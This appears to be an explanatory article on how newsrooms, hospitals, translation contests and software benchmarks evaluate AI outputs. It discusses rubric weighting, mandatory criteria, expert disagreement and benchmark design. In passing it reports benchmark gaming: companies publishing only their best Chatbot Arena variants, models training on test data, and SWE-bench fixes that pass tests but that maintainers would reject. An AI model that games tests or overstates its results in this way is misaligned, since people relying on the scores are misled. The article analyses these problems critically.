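The team next asked experts to grade the chatbot's answers with the new criteria. They had to read each conversation, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and explain it, and the task quickly proved too tedious. The developers took over the grading, believing that after the workshops they had a reasonable idea of how an expert would apply the criteria. They also adjusted the model judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the manual ones. (How far such judges can be trusted to agree with experts is a question of its own.)

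The developers may well have been right about how the experts would grade, but the study doesn't report a comparison, and a team most needs one at this stage. A developer who has heard an expert explain a criterion may still not notice the bad answer that would have made the expert add another. If one expert had graded 20 of the same answers without seeing the developers' grades, the team would have had some idea of what it was missing.

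The technical lead described another shortcut. If nearly every answer got a perfect score on a criterion, the team considered it perhaps unimportant and looked for one that separated its chatbot from a rival model. Dropping such criteria makes sense when comparing two models, but not in the final check. If two news tools both attribute every quotation correctly, attribution won't help an editor choose between them, but she would still want to know if an update broke it.

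### Tired experts and borrowed expertise

Experts got tired of the simulator as well as the grading. One could manage only two or three conversations in a 15- to 20-minute sitting before the problems began to repeat, and looked for unusual ones to stay interested. Choosing problems this way could leave the team with plenty of advice on odd cases and little on the everyday problems that lecturers are most likely to bring. The same expert thought speaking would be less tiring than typing.

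Some were also uneasy about what they were giving away. One consultant joked about handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take the consultant's job. Most were confident that a chatbot could not replace them, because their work depends on confidentiality and trust. They were willing to help partly because colleagues at their own university ran the project. They said they would have been less comfortable helping a company.

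Szymanski and colleagues recommend that teams explain in advance how they will use experts' material, agree limits on that use with the experts, and consider giving them credit as well as an hourly fee. In this project the experts' dialogues were the model for the synthetic ones, so it would be hard to tell who contributed which parts of the chatbot's advice. Journalists might have similar worries. An editor who explains how she chooses stories is writing down what the former journalist at the BBC called the "secret sauce", and she may reasonably ask whether the newsroom will sell it or use it to manage with fewer editors.

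The study covers one team and ended before lecturers used the chatbot, so it cannot show whether the shortcuts made the advice worse. The developers wanted expert judgement, had money to pay for it, and worked at the same institution as the experts, but still did much of the grading themselves. A newsroom with a small budget and a daily deadline would probably find it harder to get experts to do the grading.

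### Two newsrooms write their criteria down

*The New York Times* and *USA Today* both say they have managed to state what good work is. The evidence comes from the organisations themselves, so it is better for learning what they did than for judging how well it worked.

Journalists at *The New York Times* can use an internal tool called Echo to summarise hundreds of articles at once. Its developer, Duy Nguyen, worried that a prompt that worked on five articles might fail on the next 50. His worry was reasonable, because a prompt that fails on one article in ten has a 59% chance of showing no failures in a test on five articles, but only about a 0.5% chance in a test on 50.

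Nguyen and a colleague, Rubina Fillion, created Stet, a framework for judging AI-written copy. In *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit*, Nguyen says the most critical work took place in a room with other editors, where they turned reactions such as "this doesn't feel right" into a rubric. Some criteria are easy to check, such as whether a summary runs to more than two sentences. Others take judgement, such as whether it misses the story's main point or misrepresents the tone.

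His examples describe faults, and describing faults may be the easiest way to write down tacit judgement. Stet scores every summary automatically and also gives editors a random sample to review. If the editors find a fault in the sample that is missing from the rubric, they can add it.

The newspaper has used the same approach to improve a tool that suggests alt text, the image descriptions that screen readers speak aloud. Nguyen says this let the team introduce the tool with confidence, but gives no scores, rate of agreement between editors or count of the errors that got through.

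*USA Today* needed criteria for a tool that helps journalists request public records. Each of the 50 states has its own records laws, and officials can reject a request that cites the wrong one. Jessica Davis, who runs the company's AI products, described the project at a conference, according to GXpress' *USA Today’s Davis* (2026). The team spent months on an AI agent, a program that can carry out steps by itself, but it "kept getting things slightly wrong", which is enough to make a records request fail.

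Davis said that asking journalists for a thumbs up or thumbs down does not work. One likely reason is that a developer can't tell from a thumbs-down what is wrong with a request, such as whether it cites the wrong law or is addressed to the wrong office. Long feedback forms would give more detail, but journalists were too busy to fill them in. So the team brought a group of journalists together to work out what a successful request needs, and built those requirements into its tests. The team then had the tool ready for use within a week and added several features within days.

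That is an impressive change, though the months of earlier work probably contributed to it. GXpress doesn't report how many requests failed before and after, or what the criteria were. Microsoft, which supplied the software, says in a customer story about what seems to be the same agent that a journalist reviews, edits and sends each request. Writing one by hand could take an hour. The head of AI at Newsquest, a British publisher in the same group, credits requests made with the agent for five or six front-page stories. Those stories are a sensible sign of usefulness, but they don't show how many requests officials turned down.

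It is also easier to say what makes a good records request than a good summary. An official decides whether to accept a request, so journalists can learn from rejections. They can also look up much of what the law requires. Nobody outside the newsroom can rule on whether a summary gives the main point. The *New York Times* editors had to agree among themselves, and other editors might have agreed on something else.

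### Adding up a rubric

Once a newsroom has its criteria, developers usually want a single number so that they can compare versions of a tool. A common way to get one is to give each criterion a weight for its importance and work out the share of the total weight that an output earns:

score = Σ(weight × pass) / Σ(weight)

Here "pass" is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and Σ means the sum over all the criteria. Suppose an editor gives attribution a weight of 5, the main point 4, context 3, tone 2 and length 1, for a total of 15. At a council meeting, an opposition councillor accuses the mayor of steering a contract to a friend. One summary states as fact that the mayor did it. Another attributes the accusation to the councillor, but it is oddly breezy and doesn't explain what the contract was for.

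| Criterion | Weight | States the accusation as fact | Lacks context, wrong tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 5 | fail | pass |
| Main point | 4 | pass | pass |
| Context | 3 | pass | fail |
| Tone | 2 | pass | fail |
| Length | 1 | pass | pass |
| **Score** | **15** | **10/15 = 67%** | **10/15 = 67%** |

The editor could publish the breezy summary if she had to, though she would rather improve it. She cannot publish the one that states the accusation as fact, because doing so could lead to a libel claim. Both score 67%, so any pass mark would mean accepting both or rejecting both.

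The developer could give attribution more weight. Its weight would have to exceed 10, the combined weight of the other four criteria, for a missing attribution to lower the score more than failing everything else. With a weight of 11, the summary that states the accusation as fact would score 48%, and one that got only the attribution right would score 52%. This ranks them correctly, but weighting works less well when several criteria are essential. If a rubric has five essential criteria of equal weight, an output that fails just one of them will score at least 80%, which looks like a decent mark, however heavy the criteria are.

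Averaging over many texts hides the problem further. If a tool writes nine perfect summaries and one that fails only on attribution, its average score with the original weights is 97%.

### Criteria that a text has to pass

A better remedy is to make some criteria mandatory, so that an output that fails any of them scores zero. One developer who tried EvalGen wanted something similar, and distinguished criteria that an output may fail from those where "this must absolutely pass". If attribution were mandatory, the summary that states the accusation as fact would score 0 and the breezy one would still score 67%.

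Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, used this rule to test language models on 223 professional tasks, most of them based on real incidents in fields such as company takeovers, contract negotiation and clinical pharmacy. In each task, the obvious way to answer the request misses the real problem. Every rubric has 15 criteria: five mandatory, five "good-to-have" and five "ideal". If the answer fails any mandatory criterion, it scores zero. Otherwise:

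score = 0.40 + 0.35 × share of good-to-have criteria passed + 0.25 × share of ideal criteria passed

An answer that passes all the mandatory criteria, four of the good-to-have ones and two of the ideal ones scores 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.78. If the same answer failed one mandatory criterion, it would score 0.

One task asks for a performance improvement plan, a formal document in which a manager sets targets for a struggling employee. The employee is an engineer who has sued a former employer for wrongful termination and may sue again. A typical plan might tell him to take part in code reviews, but he could later argue in court that his colleagues refused to cooperate. Maloo reasons that one such target compromises the whole document, because the engineer's lawyer needs only one weak target to challenge it. Good formatting and four sound targets would not make up for that, so a weighted average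 would overstate the plan's quality.

The best of the 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed all the mandatory criteria on 61 of 219 tasks, or 27.9%, and scored 82.6% on average on those tasks. On the other 158 it scored zero, though it passed about 60% of the good-to-have criteria. If the formula gave partial credit for mandatory criteria, a failed answer that met four of five mandatory criteria and 60% of the rest would score 0.32 + 0.21 + 0.15 = 0.68, almost the same as the summary that could get a newspaper sued. Newer models may fail less often, but an average would still hide their failures.

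Mandatory criteria also create problems. If an output has an independent 90% chance of passing each of five criteria, it has only a 59% chance of passing them all. Grading errors also accumulate. If a grader wrongly fails sound outputs on one criterion in 20, 23% of faultless outputs will fail at least one of the five and score zero. KWBench relies on a single model judge. Maloo has no results from human professionals, so nobody knows how many of the tasks an experienced person would pass.

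A developer also learns little about progress from a score of zero. A tool that used to fail four mandatory criteria and now fails one has improved a great deal, but its score is still zero. A newsroom could avoid this by separately reporting the share of outputs that pass every mandatory criterion, the weighted score on the other criteria, and how many outputs failed each mandatory criterion.

Someone must also decide which criteria are mandatory. For KWBench, people who knew the work explained what they would notice first in each situation and which mistakes were common. Three or more language models then drafted criteria from such notes, and Maloo chose among the drafts. Asking about likely mistakes is a good way to draw out tacit judgement, since people who disagree about the ideal answer may still agree that a mistake would be disastrous. But the professionals did not make the final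 choice, and an expert who solved a problem in a way Maloo had not expected could score zero.

Editors would probably agree quickly that a summary must not invent quotations or state an accusation as fact. They may find it harder to agree on whether it must include context. A sports desk could treat missing context as a minor flaw, while a court reporter would require context, because a story that describes a man's arrest and leaves out his acquittal is unfair to him even if every sentence in it is true.

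## Can journalism share one benchmark?

Newsrooms use many of the same AI models for similar jobs, and few can afford to test each new model properly. A shared benchmark would spread the cost, but newsrooms would have to agree on what it should measure. That could be hard because a sports desk and a court reporter, for example, may disagree about whether missing context should make a summary fail.

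### Outputs, interaction and ethics

In 2024, Nishal and colleagues proposed separately evaluating the quality of a tool's outputs, the quality of people's interaction with it, and its ethical alignment, meaning how well it follows professional values and newsroom standards. A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another.

They suggest testing outputs for news values such as controversy. A developer could ask editors to mark the main controversy in each of 50 stories, then count how many of the tool's summaries mention it.

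Their example for interaction is a tool that comments on a reporter's draft. The developer would compare the draft with the version the reporter writes after reading the comments, using a program that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. A large change suggests the tool gave the reporter a new angle. It could also mean she followed bad advice and lost the point of the story, so someone would still have to read both versions.

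For ethics, a test could measure how closely the tool follows a particular newsroom's code of conduct or style guide. If the guide prohibits naming suspects before they are charged, the developer can count the outputs that name them too early. Nishal and colleagues add that turning a guide into a test gives journalists a chance to notice the guide's limitations.

The proposal is a short position paper that tests none of these measures. It argues that researchers and journalists should develop the details together, which the same research group attempted the following year.

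### A day at Northwestern

Li and colleagues studied a one-day workshop, held in the summer of 2025, where 23 people discussed what a benchmark for journalism would need. Ten worked for long-established news organisations, five for universities and only one for a local outlet. The researchers had invited people with experience of using or building generative AI tools, so the group probably knew more about such tools than most journalists.

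Participants had rated in advance how important it was to test various tasks and values. From the ratings and earlier research, the organisers chose six uses:

- extracting information, such as the names in a set of documents
- searching by meaning, for example finding a concept in transcripts
- summarising, such as writing the bullet points at the top of an article
- transforming content, for instance turning a story into a quiz
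- background research, such as finding relevant documents in an archive
- checking facts, such as the claims in a politician's speech

They also chose six values: accuracy, transparency, confidence or uncertainty, accountability, objectivity or bias, and timeliness. Small groups spent 90 minutes on each use or value, working out what a good result looks like and how to test for it. Researchers took notes instead of recording, so that people could speak without worrying about their employers' disclosure rules. The findings therefore depend on what the researchers chose to write down.

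Li and colleagues drew four design challenges from the discussions. A benchmark has to be general enough to share but specific enough to resemble somebody's work. It has to turn values into metrics even though those values vary in meaning and importance. It needs data that newsrooms own and may not want to release. And people with different goals and technical skills have to be able to adapt it.

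### One tool, two pass marks

Participants wanted different things from a summary depending on who would read it. They cared about its length and whether it would hold readers' attention if it went straight to the audience, but cared more about bias and the attribution of claims if a journalist would use it while reporting.

The accuracy a newsroom needs also depends on how it will use the output. A tool that extracts the contractor's name from 500 council contracts with 96% accuracy makes 20 mistakes. A reporter who uses the list to pick ten companies to investigate will read those ten contracts anyway, and will probably notice any wrong names. If the newsroom instead publishes the list as a searchable database, it publishes all 20 mistakes and may link a company to a contract it never had. An accuracy of 96% could be acceptable for the investigation, but the database would need every entry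 checked, so a benchmark with one pass mark for extraction would be misleading for one of these uses.

Some participants thought accuracy might matter less to certain audiences for published work, such as people who get local news through social media. That may describe how those readers behave, but it seems a poor reason to accept more errors, since a false accusation does the same harm wherever people read it.

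The conflict between timeliness and accountability is hard to capture in any benchmark. On election night, a newsroom could let a tool publish each result within seconds, or have an editor approve each one first and publish several minutes later. The tool's measured speed and error rate would be the same in both cases. The difference is whether a person has taken responsibility for the result, which depends on the newsroom rather than the model. Participants also said that AI systems are hard to hold accountable because their answers are not reproducible. If a reader complains about an error, an editor may give the model the same request the next morning, get a correct answer, and still be unable to explain what went wrong.

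Commercial pressure also affects values. In the discussion of uncertainty, someone pointed out that caution is hard when rival outlets make bolder statements than your own house style allows. A benchmark that rewarded careful wording might favour a tool that the newsroom's commercial side would like to replace.

### Who is the expert?

Benchmarks in other fields often rely on specialists to write the answers. The workshop's candidates for this role in journalism are editorial staff, lawyers and the audience, who could easily disagree about the same text. Given three summaries of a fraud trial, each could reasonably pick a different one as the best. A lawyer might insist on "alleged" in every sentence, a reader might want a plain account of what the defendant is accused of doing, and an editor might mainly want the verdict at the top.

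Asking all of them would be fairer but slow, and participants said that their organisations lacked the time and staff to build good test data. It may work better to have each of them judge the criteria they know most about. The lawyer would assess legal risk, the editor would check whether the summary captures the main point, and a few readers would say whether they understood it. The benchmark could then report these results separately, so that a newsroom could see when a model writes clear summaries that the newsroom's lawyer would not approve.

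### Benchmark or cookbook?

By the end of the day, participants disagreed about what the industry should build. Some wanted a standard benchmark, which would help newsrooms decide whether to adopt a new model and might put pressure on developers, who compete for high scores. They thought news organisations should invest together in data that represents their work, and release it.

Many others preferred a method that each newsroom could adapt, which one called a "cookbook for evaluating in a newsroom instead of a set of data". They doubted that general tasks could represent particular projects. Most tests they described from their own work were for individual stories, and many were what the workshop called "vibe-based". Florent Daudens, of the AI platform Hugging Face, told CJR that such checks only measure which chatbot's style a person prefers.

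The pressure a benchmark puts on developers is a good argument for having one, but companies can raise a score without improving the product much. CJR's article on benchmarks cites a study which found that OpenAI, Meta and Google privately tested many variants of their models on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of models, and released only the best scores. Some variants will do well partly by luck, so a company that publishes only the best of ten scores will tend to overstate how good its model is. An influential journalism benchmark would tempt companies to do the same.

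The cookbook has the opposite weakness, because if every newsroom writes its own test, a developer receives dozens of incompatible complaints and has little reason to act on any of them.

### Following a recipe

Li and colleagues built a first version of the cookbook with three notebooks, which are web documents that mix explanations with runnable code. All three cover information extraction, and each starts from a published investigation whose reporters had released their data. *The Markup* had investigated banned goods on Amazon, *The Washington Post* had found 1,500 reports of unwanted sexual behaviour on six apps, and MuckRock, a site that helps people request public records, had asked American federal agencies how they use AI to handle such requests.

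A notebook opens with a plain-language summary of the test, so that journalists can tell whether it resembles their own work. It then describes the data, including gaps and possible mistakes by the reporters. The next part sets out the task, gives the prompt and estimates what the test will cost to run. The notebook then explains how each metric represents a value such as accuracy, and provides code to compare the models' results. The prompt and the list of models are in separate blocks, so someone who can't program can change them without breaking the rest.

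Such a test could be modelled on the MuckRock story. A model would read 100 agencies' replies and classify whether each agency uses AI to process requests. Reporters would already have read the replies and recorded, say, 30 as yes, 60 as no and 10 as "unsure". They might be unsure if an agency said that its software "identifies duplicate emails" without explaining whether that involves AI.

One of the three real datasets contained "unsure" labels of this kind, and Li and colleagues used them to test how models handle uncertainty. They compared the models' answers with the entries where a person had been unsure. In the imagined example, two models could produce these results:

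| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear replies labelled correctly (of 90) | 88 | 80 |
| Clear replies labelled wrongly | 2 | 0 |
| Clear replies marked "unsure" | 0 | 10 |
| Unclear replies marked "unsure" (of 10) | 0 | 8 |
| Agreement with the reporters | 88% | 88% |

Accuracy alone can't separate the two models. Model A gives 100 answers, including 12 that the reporters would not stand behind, and nothing marks which 12 they are. Model B gives only two such answers but leaves 18 replies for a person to read. A newsroom about to publish the results should prefer model B. A reporter who only wants a rough idea of how common AI is in these agencies might choose model A to avoid the extra reading.

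Ordinary benchmarks often push developers towards model A. CJR reports that OpenAI researchers partly blame such tests for hallucination, because multiple-choice questions reward guessing over declining to answer. If two models can correctly answer 80 of 100 questions with four options each, the one that guesses the rest will score about 85, while the one that declines to answer them will score 80. If each wrong answer lost a point, the first would score about 70 and the second would still score 80.

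An "unsure" label may mean that the document is ambiguous, or only that the reporter was tired or lacked background knowledge. Having two reporters label the same replies separately would help to distinguish these cases.

The notebooks are a prototype, and Li and colleagues do not report that any newsroom has used one to choose a model. They had to infer realistic prompts from the reporters' published methods, and their three examples don't show how to weigh one value against another. Extraction is also one of the easier uses to test, because a reply usually either contains the fact in question or doesn't. A notebook for summaries would have to account for what the lawyer, the reader and the editor each need.

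### Why newsrooms keep their data

The team looked for data for a summarisation test and asked workshop participants whether their organisations would share some. Several were willing to share internal data for research, but none agreed to make it public for a benchmark. Published data was little help either. Data journalists often release the material behind a story, but the researchers found that only a small fraction of it came with the reporters' own checks.

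News organisations have good reasons not to share data for a common benchmark. Drafts and source documents can contain confidential information, and removing it takes time. News organisations also compete for readers and revenue, and a newsroom that paid its editors to grade 500 summaries and then shared the grades would be giving them to its rivals as well as to AI companies. Participants worried that those companies would train on any data they released.

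Training on test data, which researchers call contamination, can ruin a benchmark. A model that has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and can solve 60% of the others will score 72. Another model that has never seen the questions and can solve 65% of them will score 65, so a newsroom that trusts the ranking will buy the worse model. The notebooks may have the same problem, because the reporting behind them has been public since 2019, 2020 and 2025, and newer models may have been trained on it.

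Some participants also worried that outsiders couldn't check an evaluation that used internal data. If a newsroom announces that a model got 94% of its questions right, readers can't tell whether the questions were hard or the answers were sensible.

Organisations could avoid some of this by publishing the criteria and a few worked examples while a trusted outsider keeps the rest of the test and runs it for them. News also has an advantage over most fields, because every day brings events that no existing model has trained on. A benchmark could use new stories each month and release the old ones, but someone would have to grade each new set, which again takes staff time. Li and colleagues suggest working on ways for newsrooms to donate data, remove sensitive parts and control who has access.

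Some tests need no internal data. The 22 broadcasters in the EBU and BBC study could share a set of questions because they were examining answers any member of the public might get from a chatbot. Their common problem was also narrow, which made it easier to agree on a test.

### A benchmark inside one publisher

A large publisher can avoid the data problem by building its own benchmark. Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) describe in *Reading the News* how they did this with Bonnier News, which publishes newspapers and magazines across Sweden. They further trained a small model from the French company Mistral on 14.6 million of the publisher's articles and a smaller amount of other text, producing BonLM. To test whether the training had helped, they built BonEval from one publication's quizzes and from articles they had kept out of the training data.

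The table compares the best version of BonLM with Mistral's own version for following instructions. All scores run up to 100.

| Task | What earns a high score | Mistral | BonLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Similar wording to the published headline | 29.3 | 29.8 |
| Opening paragraph | Similar wording to the published one | 32.0 | 35.0 |
| Bullet-point summary | Similar wording to the published one | 46.3 | 49.9 |
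| Topic | Choosing the publisher's label | 71.9 | 70.5 |
| Central people, places and organisations | Matching the publisher's tags | 23.2 | 24.0 |
| Quiz | Correct answers | 57.8 | 67.0 |
| **Average** | | **43.4** | **46.0** |

On the Swedish part of EuroEval, a general benchmark, BonLM averaged 57.2 and Mistral 58.8. A publisher that used only this test might have concluded that the training had made the model worse. This is the best evidence so far that a benchmark made from news can reveal something a general one misses.

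It is less clear that BonLM has become better at journalism. Nearly 60% of its lead over Mistral's model comes from the quiz, which covers subjects such as animals, sport and history. Knowing more about Sweden is useful, but it is a different skill from writing a good summary. The headline scores hardly differ, and the summary scores come from only 100 examples.

BonEval treats whoever wrote the published text as the expert, so a good headline that uses different words gets a low score. The benchmark also mixes publications, so a model could raise its average score by writing more like a tabloid while becoming less useful to the group's financial newspaper.

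The team left out quizzes on current affairs and tried to remove questions whose answers change over time, such as how many prime ministers Britain has had. This keeps the answer key correct for longer, but it means BonEval barely tests timeliness, one of the six values from Northwestern.

Borggren and colleagues say that automatic scores alone do not allow firm claims about real-world usefulness, and they plan to design human evaluations with journalists. They cannot release the data or the model for business and legal reasons, so other publishers can copy the method but not run the test.

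One comparison suggests that results can carry over between publishers. The team also tested the models on summaries from *Aftonbladet*, using a dataset that another media group, Schibsted, introduced in 2024. BonLM beat Mistral's model there too, by 47.2 to 45.1. On search-engine headlines from *Svenska Dagbladet*, the two were almost level, much as they were on Bonnier's own headlines. Schibsted's datasets also show that a news company will sometimes release test data, at least when the material is close to what it has already published.

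### Grading AI reporters automatically

A test can cover much more of a reporter's job and still measure it narrowly. *Robo-Reporters* (Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee, 2026) compared four ways of setting up an AI agent to do journalism. One did everything in a single process, one followed a fixed chain of steps, one divided the job among researcher, writer and editor roles, and one revised its work until it judged the result good enough. All four used Claude Sonnet 4 and the same search tools. Each attempted 50 tasks once, for a total of 200 runs, with ten tasks at each of five levels, from verifying a claim to investigating hidden conflicts of interest.

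The researchers prepared the correct answers themselves, and a program scored the agents' accuracy by measuring similarity and matching keywords. This method is reasonable for a yes-or-no fact check. For a timeline, it has the same weakness as word overlap, since an entry can reverse the meaning and still contain most of the right words.

The team of three agents had the highest average accuracy, at 84.7%, and the self-revising agent had the lowest, at 70.6%. Kraishan and colleagues recommend the team to newsrooms that need accuracy, but their statistical test doesn't firmly support this. If the four designs were equally accurate, differences at least this large would appear by chance 6.6% of the time, which is above the researchers' 5% limit. Each design was also run only once per task, so a newsroom should treat the ranking as a reason to do its own test.

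They also gave each design a transparency score from 0 to 1. Attribution of sources made up 30% of the score, visible reasoning 25%, admitting uncertainty 20%, and documentation of methods 25%. The last column below shows the score for a newsroom that cares more about sources and so weights attribution at 50% and documentation at 5%.

| Design | Attribution | Documentation | Published score | Score with more weight on sources |
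|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-revising | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.491 | 0.405 |
| Single process | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.486 | 0.365 |
| Fixed chain | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.481 | 0.547 |
| Team | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.450 | 0.538 |

The self-revising agent falls from first to third, and the team rises from last to second, although no agent's behavior has changed. Neither set of weights is wrong, because an engineer investigating a fault would want detailed logs, while an editor checking a story would want to see the sources.

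The attribution scores are also flawed, because they mostly reflect whether an answer ended with a separate list of sources. The single-process agent almost never added one and got the lowest score, even though it cited the most sources, an average of 4.2 per answer. It named them in the text, as news stories normally do, so it lost points for following journalistic practice.

Kraishan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess narrative quality, style or whether the results would interest an audience, and that expert graders would allow a fuller assessment. An agent could get full marks for a timeline that no editor would publish because it is dull or starts in the wrong place. The tasks also involved no interviews. Newer models would probably be more accurate, but keyword matching would be no better at measuring how well a story is told.

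### What could newsrooms share?

There is little other evidence. *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* (Dungee, 2026), a literature review for the research organisation Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), found that researchers have paid little attention to how newsrooms should evaluate AI tools, and that existing studies ignore the business side of journalism. For instance, a benchmark might show that one model's summaries are slightly better than another's, but not whether the improvement would bring in enough readers to pay for the more expensive model.

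In a note to the review, CNTI's director, Amy Mitchell, says that no single set of measures works for every use. She recommends starting with questions about the task, such as who will use the output and how often the underlying data changes. Her advice supports the people at Northwestern who wanted a cookbook, but it doesn't rule out shared tests for narrow tasks, such as the one the broadcasters ran.

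Newsrooms could probably share a test for faults that nearly all of them reject, such as invented quotations and claims credited to the wrong person. They could rule out models that do badly and run their own tests on the rest. For these local tests, CJR recommends "fail tests" on the tasks a newsroom cares about most. Judgments about a story's main point, tone and amount of context would stay in the local tests, because editors have good reasons to disagree about them.

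This division would help large organisations more than small ones. A newspaper with four reporters is unlikely to build its own test, and newspapers that small had little say in a workshop with one participant from local media. It could use a similar newspaper's results if that newspaper had recorded which model it tested and when, what kind of documents it used, who graded the outputs and whether readers would see them unedited. Li and colleagues hope that newsrooms will use the notebooks as a template for such records, and that the collected tests might eventually represent journalism as a whole. Until then, an editor could start with the test most similar to her work and rerun it on 20 of her own documents.

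## What happens when professionals in other fields grade the work?

Newsrooms have rarely compared automatic scores with editors' judgments of the same outputs. Researchers have made similar comparisons in radiology, translation and software, and OpenAI has paid professionals in 44 occupations to compare AI models' work with work by people. In most of these studies, the professionals were stricter than the cheaper measure. They also disagreed with each other quite often, so their grades need checking too.

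### Five tools in one hospital

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed the radiology department of a major American hospital for 11 months in 2019 as it decided which AI tools to adopt. They observed 31 meetings and interviewed the managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists.

The managers started with the developers' published scores. For most of the tools, this was the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), a standard measure in radiology. It is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. The tumour tool had a similar score for how closely its outlines matched those of experts.

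| What the tool does | Score its developers reported | After the hospital's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines brain tumours on scans | 0.79 to 0.91 | Went further |
| Estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Went further |
| Moves urgent chest X-rays up the queue | 0.85 to 0.97 | Went further |
| Looks for cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Future unclear |
| Classifies suspicious areas on breast ultrasound images | 0.88 | Future unclear |

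The developers of the two breast tools also reported beating radiologists, by 0.11 on mammograms and about 0.05 on ultrasound.

The hospital then ran its own trials, and all five tools disappointed the managers. One manager called the tumour outlines "atrocious" because they included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. Lebovitz and colleagues don't give the trial scores, so it is hard to say how far each tool fell short.

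### The answer and how a doctor reaches it

An AUC measures only how well a tool matches the recorded answers. The managers had checked that qualified people supplied those answers, and now they looked at how those people had worked. The readers for the mammogram tool had not looked at patients' earlier images, because the researchers wanted people and the tool to judge the same evidence. In a hospital, a radiologist who skipped the earlier images would be committing malpractice. A white patch that has looked the same for six years is usually less worrying than one that appeared since last year, and a reader who sees only today's image can't tell which it is. A tool that beats readers working this way may not beat radiologists doing their normal job.

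Lebovitz and colleagues call the recorded answers *know-what* and the practice that produces them *know-how*. The label "malignant" is know-what. Know-how includes comparing old images, ordering another kind of scan, phoning a colleague, and judging how sure to be before recommending a biopsy. A model trained on images and labels learns to connect the two, but it does not learn what a radiologist does when she is unsure about an image. Radiologists sued over a wrong diagnosis defend themselves by showing that they followed proper procedures. Journalists similarly have to answer for whether they called the company they accused.

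The managers also began to doubt the answers themselves, and one admitted to having no idea how good the experts who supplied them were. A biopsy or a long follow-up can settle many cancer diagnoses, but both are expensive, and the hospital relied on a single radiologist's opinion for most of its breast ultrasound cases. No further test is likely to settle a child's bone age. In its trial, the hospital averaged two senior radiologists' opinions. If one says 10 years 2 months and the other says 11 years, the recorded answer is 10 years 7 months. A tool that answers 11 years matches one radiologist exactly, but the hospital would mark it as five months out.

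The trials are also weak evidence against the tools, since a tool might do badly because it followed another hospital's standard, which could be just as acceptable. The study does show that a high published score was a poor guide to whether these doctors would be satisfied.

Three of the tools went further despite the disappointing trials, mainly because of how the hospital meant to use them. The managers thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that even a flawed tool would improve it. They hoped the bone-age tool would improve a method on which experts often disagreed. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read the images, so the managers could accept false alarms as long as it didn't miss urgent cases. By contrast, when the mammogram tool and a radiologist disagreed, the managers often couldn't tell which was wrong. The ultrasound tool also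 required a radiologist to draw a box around each suspicious area, which took extra time.

### Translators who mark every mistake

Developers of machine translation have long compared their systems in an annual contest called WMT. Translations, like summaries, have no single correct wording, so the organisers ask people to rate them. Many raters have been crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks who need not be translators.

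In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professional translators grade English-to-German and Chinese-to-English output from the 2020 contest. The translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which they mark each error and record its type and severity. The score is the sum of the error penalties, so lower is better.

The table shows two translations of the sentence "The court has not yet ruled on the mayor's appeal", translated back into English. In this example, a grader deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error.

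| Translation | Errors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "The court has ruled on the mayor's appeal" | One major: reverses the meaning | 5 |
| "The court did not yet ruled over the mayor's appeal" | Two minor: grammar, wrong preposition | 2 |

A reader who gives only an overall impression might well prefer the first translation because it is smoother. Marking errors forces the translator to compare that translation with the original and notice the missing "not". The translators could also see the whole document, which helps with words whose meaning depends on an earlier sentence.

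The crowd workers' ratings correlated poorly with the professionals' MQM scores, so the two groups could easily favour different systems. The professionals also rated human translations clearly better than machine translations, which was evidence against some researchers' claims that machines already translated as well as people. The newest of these systems dates from 2020, so the size of that gap is a poor guide to current models, but the problem with the crowd's ratings doesn't depend on how good the systems are.

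By 2023, MQM was a common gold standard in WMT's contest for automatic metrics, according to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023). Researchers enter scoring programs in this contest, and the organisers check how well each program's scores match those of professional translators. Developers can then use the best programs without paying translators each time. For the 2022 contest, Google paid 11 professional translators to grade translations in two language pairs, and Unbabel used four for a third pair. Two or three people graded each segment, usually a sentence, and the organisers averaged their scores.

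Even with a detailed scheme and the full document, the translators often disagreed. Agreement between pairs of translators was about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, where 1 is perfect agreement. Other grading methods had produced even less agreement.

A newsroom could mark errors in summaries in much the same way, counting a lost attribution as major and a clumsy phrase as minor. Developers would learn more from this than from an overall score out of five. But with the penalties above, five clumsy phrases would lower the score as much as one reversed verdict, so the newsroom would still need some mandatory criteria.

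### Code that passes its tests

Programmers have much better automatic tests than journalists do. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a fix, and a program runs the code to check whether it now behaves correctly. In the projects themselves, maintainers also read each proposed fix and decide whether to merge it into the project.

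For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) They also reviewed 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

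The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, so METR treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate a model could be expected to reach. If a model passes the tests on 60% of the problems and maintainers would accept its fixes for 25%, METR's adjusted acceptance rate is 25/68, or 37%. The gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate is then 23 percentage points instead of 35. The actual gap averaged 35 points before the adjustment and 24 after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

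The gap looks larger when METR measures it by how long tasks take a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of completing a 50-minute task according to the tests, but only a task of about eight minutes according to the maintainers. GPT-5 ranked second of the five models by the tests, at 39 minutes, but tied for last by the maintainers' verdicts, at two minutes. METR warns that these estimates are rough and is confident only that the tests gave much too high a figure.

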